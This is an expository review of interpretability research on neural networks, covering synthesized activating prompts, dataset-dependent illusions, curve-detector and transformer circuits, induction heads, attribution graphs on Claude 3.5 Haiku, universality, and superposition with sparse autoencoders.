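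The clearest result came from a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Prompts that strongly excited it contained "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" also excited it, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. A dataset search would probably miss some of these prompts. At a typical level of fluency, synthesized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above those of the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text.

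The search was unreliable, however. Over 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many other things, so the label "example" fits only the upper part of its range. Thompson and colleagues could not work out what a neuron in layer 3 does. It responded to list numbers, the word "depending" and perhaps words for components.

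They also tested EPO on 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts activated these directions more strongly than the best examples from 100 million tokens of real text. When they counted only reasonably fluent prompts, the real text did slightly better.

### Success rates on hundreds of features

Later work mostly replaced neurons with sparse autoencoder features, which are supposed to be more specific targets. *ContextBench* tested several methods on 205 such features from Gemma and Llama models. It compared the strongest activation each method achieved, counting only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

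| Method | Beat the top-activating real text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a description and top examples | 17.3% of features |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO with inpainting | 96.9% |

The inpainting version is meant to make larger changes than single swaps. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus some others chosen at random, and a second language model rewrites the rest. It beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%. Another version, in which GPT-4o suggests rewordings of EPO's current prompts, beat plain EPO on 57%.

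These success rates depend on a generous definition of fluency. Cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency in a check on some of the outputs, but an upper limit of 9 allows a lot of strange text. One of EPO's prompts for Pythia, "naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m", has a cross-entropy of about 7, while Thompson and colleagues found an average of 3.7 for real passages of the same length. Both figures come from Pythia, but the benchmark used other models, so they are only a rough guide.

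The optimizer can also satisfy the target in an unintended way. Another task in *ContextBench* was to rewrite one sentence of a story so that the model would predict a certain next word. One story was about a politician's healthcare plan, and the target was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO inserted "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which made the medical meaning more likely. This reveals something about the model's associations, but someone who saw only the score would draw the wrong conclusion.

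*ADAPT* compared methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ignoring fluency. Its algorithm first builds prompts token by token, using tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then refines them with both gradient-guided swaps and swaps generated by the model. To keep the prompts varied, it develops three groups separately. The method reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6%, and a gradient-free search on 84.0%.

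In these tests, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, but EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4% in *ContextBench*. The results are compatible because *ContextBench* excluded most of GCG's output for lack of fluency, while *ADAPT* compared raw activations. *ADAPT* also ran GCG on six prompts independently and counted the best one, whereas EPO produced related prompts with different degrees of fluency.

*ADAPT* directly tests the gradient estimate that all these methods share. Successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the estimate's ranking, whereas an accurate estimate would have placed most of them near the top. The top ranks did contain a disproportionate share of the largest improvements, so the gradient is a poor predictor of which swaps will succeed but occasionally leads to a very good token. The gradient is nearly right on images because each step is small, but every token swap is too large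 a change for that to hold.

On 50 features weighted towards difficult ones, the final activations from repeated GCG runs on the same prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in real text. Starting from fluent text worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. A low activation at the end of one run may therefore mean only that the search failed.

More surprisingly, adding a fluency penalty, which penalizes strange text, lowered the activations GCG reached without making its prompts any clearer to the three raters. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.65 between activation and rating. The raters also judged *ADAPT*'s prompts clearer than GCG's. On images, a search without regularization produces noise, so the two domains seem to differ in how much they need it. The result may also reflect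 the choice of targets, because a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to one particular word gives the search something recognizable to find.

The ratings do not show that the prompts add to what real text already reveals, because the raters also had an explanation of each feature and its top-activating examples. Borowski and colleagues' earlier test was harder because participants had to use the synthetic images to predict a response to something new.

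### Reading real text instead

The usual alternative is to collect top-activating examples from a large body of text. One run of the model over the text covers every neuron, while synthesis needs a separate search for each one. *ADAPT* reports 80 seconds per feature, so covering a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a single processor about 15 days. Real text is also fluent by definition, so nobody has to guess whether a garbled prompt reflects the neuron or a weakness of the search.

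The examples can still mislead, because they depend on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on sentences from four sources and looked at those that most activated unit 221 of the final layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have had a clear and convincing explanation of the unit.

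Unit 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a unit's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for single units, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the four sources, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The team then replaced the units with random directions in the same space, and the annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 sets. This resembles a randomization test, but it randomizes the direction instead of the model's weights. The sets for single units were no more coherent than those for random directions, so their coherence was not evidence that BERT uses those units to represent the concepts.

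Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the four sources occupy largely separate regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier can tell the sources apart. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction in a region will therefore have something in common, but in another region the furthest sentences will be about something else. Some of the patterns were probably annotators' mistakes, since the annotators occasionally found a pattern in random sentences.

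Some of the patterns were real. In about a quarter of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the unit's whole range of activation within one source. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages in only 7.4% of cases.

The result is less damaging for MLP neurons, because the 25 units came from the residual stream, where a single entry has no special meaning in theory. They were entries in the vector that BERT outputs at a marker placed at the start of each sentence. In InceptionV1, where ReLU acts on each channel, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than single neurons. The warning about datasets applies to both residual stream entries and neurons, because a search can only find text that the dataset contains.

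Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Synthesized prompts can provide a further check because they do not depend on any dataset. For one feature in *ContextBench*, the top-activating examples mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts mentioning famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading published description, and the prompts GPT-4o wrote from it barely activated the feature. EPO did not use the description, and its prompts showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1".

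## Circuit analysis, from an image classifier to transformers

Synthesized inputs and top-activating examples show what activates a neuron, but not how earlier parts of the network produce that response or how later parts use it. Circuit analysis is meant to explain both. In InceptionV1, researchers could often do this by examining the weights between neurons. In transformers, examining the weights worked for some attention heads but not for the MLP layers. Researchers who study circuits in large language models now mostly change activations and observe the effects, or trace the computation through a simpler network trained to imitate the model.

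### Three claims about neural networks

Olah and colleagues built their programme on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often just a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This claim is known as universality.

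"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper's third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. Circuit research could survive without universality, the paper argued, but it would look different. If the claim holds, researchers can build something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

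### Ten neurons that detect curves

Most researchers accept that vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors lie in between, which made them a good test case. Seven pieces of evidence support the claim that these neurons detect curves. Images synthesized to activate them show curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. They respond to drawn curves but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. As a photograph rotates, one detector stops responding and the next starts. The other three pieces of evidence concern the weights. The neurons' incoming weights implement a method for finding curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output, and a copy with hand-set weights behaves much like the original.

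In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested how the ten curve neurons in one layer behave. For one neuron, which is active in about 11% of cases, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The neuron's strong activations reliably came from curves.

Many of those images showed clocks, however, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. Before the ReLU, its value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so each activation's exact contribution is the activation multiplied by its weight. The team synthesized images from these contributions and saw curves, including faint ones that Cammarata had missed.

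Weak activations fit the label less well than strong ones and are far more common. When the team extrapolated from the hand labels to all of ImageNet, most curves seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all, though labelling errors probably explain part of this. The team then weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, since strong activations have more effect on later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible but unproven.

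Drawn curves gave the clearest results. Some excited the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles excited it less than curves did, but its response grew as their corners became rounder. The neuron does detect curves, but not robustly, since barely visible changes in a curve's orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

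### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

The curve neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights between them trace out a curve, and are positive for detectors with similar orientations and negative for those with opposite orientations.

A made-up example shows why these weights pick out curves. Suppose a neuron checks five points along an arc. At each point it adds 1 if an early detector finds a piece of curve with the right orientation, and subtracts 1 if it finds the opposite orientation. The neuron then subtracts 3 from the total and applies ReLU. A complete arc gives 5 − 3 = 2. A straight line that fits the arc only in the middle gives 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. An arc bending the other way gives −5 − 3 = −8, which ReLU also turns into 0.

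The weights for the ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of each other, so anyone who understands one detector largely understands them all. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. It comes from a symmetry of images, since curves occur at every angle, and text has no obvious counterpart to that symmetry.

The hardest test was to rebuild the circuit. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a short program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's do, but coped less well with colour and texture. The result shows that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves, and a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced a network that didn't work. InceptionV1's neurons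 may still do other things, and the team did not understand the role of many of its small weights.

Researchers could also understand larger circuits. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and right, and over several layers each inhibits the other before a final set of neurons responds to both. The network could instead have checked for a jumble of fur, eyes and snout. Removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right, as this account predicts.

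The team had expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Even then the list was incomplete, because the ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that fill such gaps.

### Splitting an attention head in two

Reading weights this way requires that the connections between positions be fixed and that the neurons at both ends be meaningful. Transformers met neither condition, so Elhage and colleagues began with small models that had only attention layers.

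"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Layers read from and write to the stream only through matrices, so multiplying an early layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix gives the "virtual weights" between them, however far apart they are. The stream is too crowded to read directly. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to it as it has dimensions. Some neurons and attention heads seem to specialize in deleting what earlier layers wrote.

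A head's computation splits into two parts that can be studied separately. Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j. The head adds to position i

Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_OV xⱼ, where A(i,j) = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ).

The query-key matrix W_QK, the product of the head's query and key matrices, determines which positions the head reads from. The output-value matrix W_OV, the product of its output and value matrices, determines what the head copies from those positions.

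In a model with one attention layer, the QK and OV matrices can both be written as tables of tokens. The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. The OV table shows how attending to a token changes the probability of every possible next token. Together they describe patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the model, at "in", attends back to "keep" and predicts "mind".

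These tables also predict a particular kind of mistake. What the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the tables.

But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues could look up the largest entries, and they used eigenvalues to summarize the rest. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted set of tokens that the table maps onto a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens makes the same tokens more likely to come next, which is roughly what copying means. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying.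 The measure isn't conclusive, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

### How an induction head works

With two attention layers, heads can work together. The best-known result is the induction head, which works with a second head to continue repeated text. After "A B … A", it predicts "B", so after "Aunt Sally smiled and Aunt", the model should predict "Sally".

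1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Sally" now also contains the information that "Aunt" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the final "Aunt". Its QK matrix matches this query with keys that contain "Aunt" as the *previous* token, so the best match is the position of "Sally".
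3. The head's OV matrix copies "Sally" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

The table gives invented matching scores and the attention weights that result from them.

| Token | Previous token in the key | Matching score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sally | Aunt | 5 | 0.97 |
| smiled | Sally | 0 | 0.01 |
| and | smiled | 0 | 0.01 |
| Aunt | and | 0 | 0.01 |

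A one-layer model can't do this, because its key for "Sally" contains no information about the previous word. The model can only copy tokens that often follow "Aunt" in general.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two main ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Much like the drawn curves used on InceptionV1, the random tokens isolate the proposed rule from everything that usually accompanies it. Second, they checked the weights. If the account is right, the QK matrix, traced back through the previous-token head, should match identical tokens, and the OV matrix should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. For all the induction heads, both matrices scored near the maximum on this measure.

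Induction heads also illustrate why attention maps can mislead. An induction head's map correctly shows that the prediction came from "Sally", but the previous-token head's map doesn't show that the prediction also depends on that head. Gradients may miss this dependence too, because an attention weight as high as 0.97 is close to saturated.

The team later found a bug in the code that generated their diagram of connections between heads. The corrected diagram still had the link to the previous-token head but included others, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic explanation held, but the model was more complex than it had seemed.

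The explanation also covers only part of the computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the explanation would also have to show how the model detects that a sequence is repeating and how attending to the right token leads to its final prediction.

### Why the MLP layers resisted

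MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers can still multiply matrices, as before, to trace connections between these layers and the rest of the network, but they cannot multiply through an MLP layer because it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. They have to work out what each neuron responds to, as in InceptionV1.

Elhage and colleagues could rarely work out what a neuron did, even though the nonlinear function should in theory encourage features to line up with single neurons. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

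Polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated meanings, make weights very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for up to 25 relationships. InceptionV1 had polysemantic neurons too, but enough of its other neurons had one clear meaning for researchers to trace whole circuits. Elhage and colleagues suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. According to a later note on their paper, another group had found considerable evidence by 2023 that a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic.

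### The indirect-object circuit

The next landmark was a circuit in an ordinary language model, found mostly by experiment. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. They traced the effects of individual attention heads along specific connections, using a form of activation patching. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as involved in the task and sorted them into seven groups.

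In their account, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that "name mover" heads give to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. Induction heads help detect the repeated name, so a mechanism known from toy models also appears in a real one.

The team proposed testing circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model when everything else is switched off. To switch off the other heads, the team replaced their outputs with averages over similar sentences in which no name is repeated. On average, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one in the full model and 3.10 higher with the circuit alone, or 87% of the full model's difference. A circuit is complete if removing the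 same heads from it and from the full model has the same effect, and minimal if it contains no heads it doesn't need.

The circuit was weakest on completeness. It did well when the team removed heads at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. GPT-2's backup heads are one reason such tests are hard to pass. The circuit also leaves all the MLP layers running, so the 87% measures how well it explains attention, not the whole computation.

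*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that faithfulness scores can change a lot with apparently minor choices, such as whether one switches off whole heads or individual connections. These choices also partly define the task the circuit has to perform. For example, replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences preserves information about the type of sentence, so the circuit doesn't have to work it out. A score of 87% therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

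A later note on Elhage and colleagues' paper points out that the GPT-2 analysis covers only a narrow range of text. The researchers who studied curve detectors examined those neurons' responses across all of ImageNet, whereas the GPT-2 circuit explains what 26 heads do in sentences built from a few templates. The same heads may do other things in other text.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, returned to the MLP layers by replacing the neurons. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using features that are mostly inactive and usually easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

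aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)
ŷˡ = Σ W_dec aᵏ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

Here xˡ is the stream at layer l, aˡ are the feature activations, and ŷˡ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, and each pair of layers k and l has its own matrix W_dec. Training penalizes errors in this estimate and the number of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

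Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. It is still far too low for the replacement to be used in place of the original.

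To study a single prompt, the team therefore adds correction terms for whatever the features miss. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors used in normalization at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and the features affect each other linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

the source's activation times the total weight of all frozen paths between the two. This is gradient times input again, but without the usual approximation error, since every curved step along these paths is either frozen or part of a feature.

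Suppose two features feed into a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. A feature for state capitals has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. If the correction terms contribute −0.5, the "Austin" feature receives 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5. A reader of the graph can interpret the 3 and the 2, but the −0.5 has no known meaning.

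The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold but loses around 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand, because no automatic method grouped them well enough.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

A replacement model can produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism, so its graph is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such hypotheses by changing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with another path directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged. When the team replaced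 the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word of the next line, but changing them at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

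These results strongly support particular claims. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. But they usually changed many features at once and, when testing a group, chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention frozen. Some agreement is automatic, because direct effects on features before the end of the edited range follow from the method. They give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

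Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the strength of the graphs' links between features matched the effect of removing the earlier feature on the later one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with every further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

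Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. That rate is good for finding a few examples of a mechanism but poor for checking why a model did something in a specific case.

Some of the failures occur because the method freezes attention. On a prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" and leaves out the role of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, since the 2021 method explained this step. Freezing attention also hides how the model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question. With a scrambled request for malware, almost everything on the prompt's tokens was a correction term, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases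 where a model gives an answer because something prevented a feature from becoming active.

### What recurs from model to model

The evidence for universality in vision came from simple features. Besides curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in several architectures, including some networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects. The team did not compare whole circuits across models, and it warned that two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, one might detect fur and the other a dog's body.

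Induction heads are the best example of circuit analysis in language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found them in models of many sizes. They appear during a short phase early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. The evidence that the heads cause this improvement is strong for small models without MLP layers and mainly correlational for large ones. The mechanism also varies between models, with some building induction heads from heads that reach further back than one token.

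In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reproduced the circuit for indirect objects in a larger GPT-2. They found that about 78% of its heads overlapped with those for a different task, naming the colour of an object. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads performing a given function sometimes changed, but the overall method stayed the same.

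Individual neurons recur much less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the others. For *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on problems from group theory. The networks all learned solutions from the same family, but which of those solutions a given network learned was arbitrary.

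A researcher can therefore expect a new transformer to have induction heads, but will have to find them again. A list of neurons or head numbers from one model is almost useless for the next, even with the same architecture and training data. There is little evidence that specific circuits recur between image classifiers and language models. The closest link is that a convolution is mathematically equivalent to a set of attention heads that each attend to a fixed relative position, as a previous-token head does. Elhage and colleagues also cite work showing that vision models with attention often develop two-dimensional versions of these heads.

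### What survived and what researchers replaced

Researchers studying transformer circuits still ask the questions Olah and colleagues asked of curve detectors: what a unit responds to, what produces that response and what uses it. Artificial inputs are still among the best tests. Ameisen and colleagues tested addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly when each was active. They found that they had mislabelled many of these features when they had only text examples to go by. For instance, a feature they thought meant "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

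Interventions have also become more important. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment confirmed that separate features handle the last digit, but not a precise rule for what happens when they are suppressed.

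Researchers have largely given up reading mechanisms from the weights between neurons, and replacing neurons with features does not solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues computed the virtual weights between their features and found that many of the largest ones linked unrelated concepts. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The weights made sense when the team considered only features active during addition. For general text, they had to adjust each weight by how often the two features were active together. This changed the ranking of connections so much that the result depended heavily on the data as well as the weights.

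None of this work on large language models includes an equivalent of the hand-built curve circuit. Suppressing a feature shows that it matters on a given prompt, and swapping it shows that the model uses it roughly as expected. Rebuilding a mechanism from scratch also tests whether the explanation leaves out a necessary step, but this is not yet possible for language models except on small, well-defined tasks.

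## Sparse dictionaries and the superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation for the polysemantic neurons in a transformer's MLP layers is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The most popular way to find those directions is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The features an SAE extracts are usually easy to label, but since 2025 researchers have found that the labels can be almost as good when the language model, or part of the SAE, has random weights.

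### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons can represent three features, say fur, wheels and sky, if it gives them directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), sky = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When three features have directions 120 degrees apart, each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so each feature present lowers the readings for the other two, an effect called interference. A ReLU removes part of the interference by setting negative readings to zero.

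| Present | Activation | Readings (fur, wheels, sky) | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Fur, and wheels at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. The first, for example, is positive for fur and negative for wheels and sky. A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, but a faint one is lost when a strong one is also active, and all three cancel out when they are active together.

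The network could instead give fur and wheels a neuron each and ignore sky. Which option is better depends on how often the features occur. If each is present at full strength with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for ignoring sky and guessing sky's average value. The triangle is better when p is below 1/3 and worse when p is above it. At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for ignoring sky. At p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25. Without the ReLU, even a single active feature would leave an error of 0.5, and the triangle would never be worthwhile.

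### What the toy models showed

To see whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimized the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

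When features were often present, the network kept the most important ones, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU always did this. As features became rarer, the ReLU network stored more of them than it had dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon.

The researchers also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

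Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is that direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, so the three features together account for both dimensions. In an opposite pair, each feature gets 1/2. When the team trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions like these, and a small change in how rare a feature was could make a network switch abruptly from one arrangement to another.

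These experiments show that superposition can arise through ordinary training, but not that it occurs in language models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of the neat geometry was peculiar to their toy networks.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. If many features share a small residual stream, some of the virtual weights between them should be accidents of the shared space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had studied this effect in toy networks. In the transformer, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss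 by only 0.01 nats. However, the helpful weights that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so these features may not be the best way to divide up the computation.

### From the visual cortex to language models

The method for undoing superposition is older than the hypothesis and comes from the study of biological vision. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain represents images by sparse coding, which describes each small patch of an image as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. When they learned such a dictionary from photographs of natural scenes, the patterns were short edges at particular places and angles, much like those that excite simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

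In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and they used sparse coding to recover those vectors. In a 2021 paper, Olshausen and his co-authors learned dictionaries from the activations of a transformer.

An SAE learns its dictionary with a small neural network. Given an activation x, it computes

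z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|.

The encoder computes which features are present, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest entries of z. For Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, a typical SAE has 73,728 features.

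The sparsest description of an activation can differ from the one the network uses. In the triangle, fur and wheels together give (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Describing this as fur plus wheels incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a spare dictionary entry pointing in that direction would incur only λ. If fur and wheels often appear together, the SAE can reduce its penalty by learning a "fur and wheels" feature that the network never had.

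In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and extracted thousands of features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. Another team obtained similar results on small open models. By 2024, researchers had scaled SAEs to production models, with up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. One of the Claude features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Holding this feature at a high value made the model mention the bridge constantly.

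### Back to InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, then applied SAEs to the network on which the circuits programme had begun. She trained them on five early layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet picture. Earlier work made curves an unusually good test, because researchers already knew where the ten curve neurons left gaps and could check any new detector with drawn curves. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps.

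The SAEs also split neurons with several meanings into separate features. One neuron responded to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side, and it split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Another responded to curves in two very different orientations. It split into a feature for each curve, plus one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected this last feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the combined feature grew weaker and the single-curve features grew stronger.

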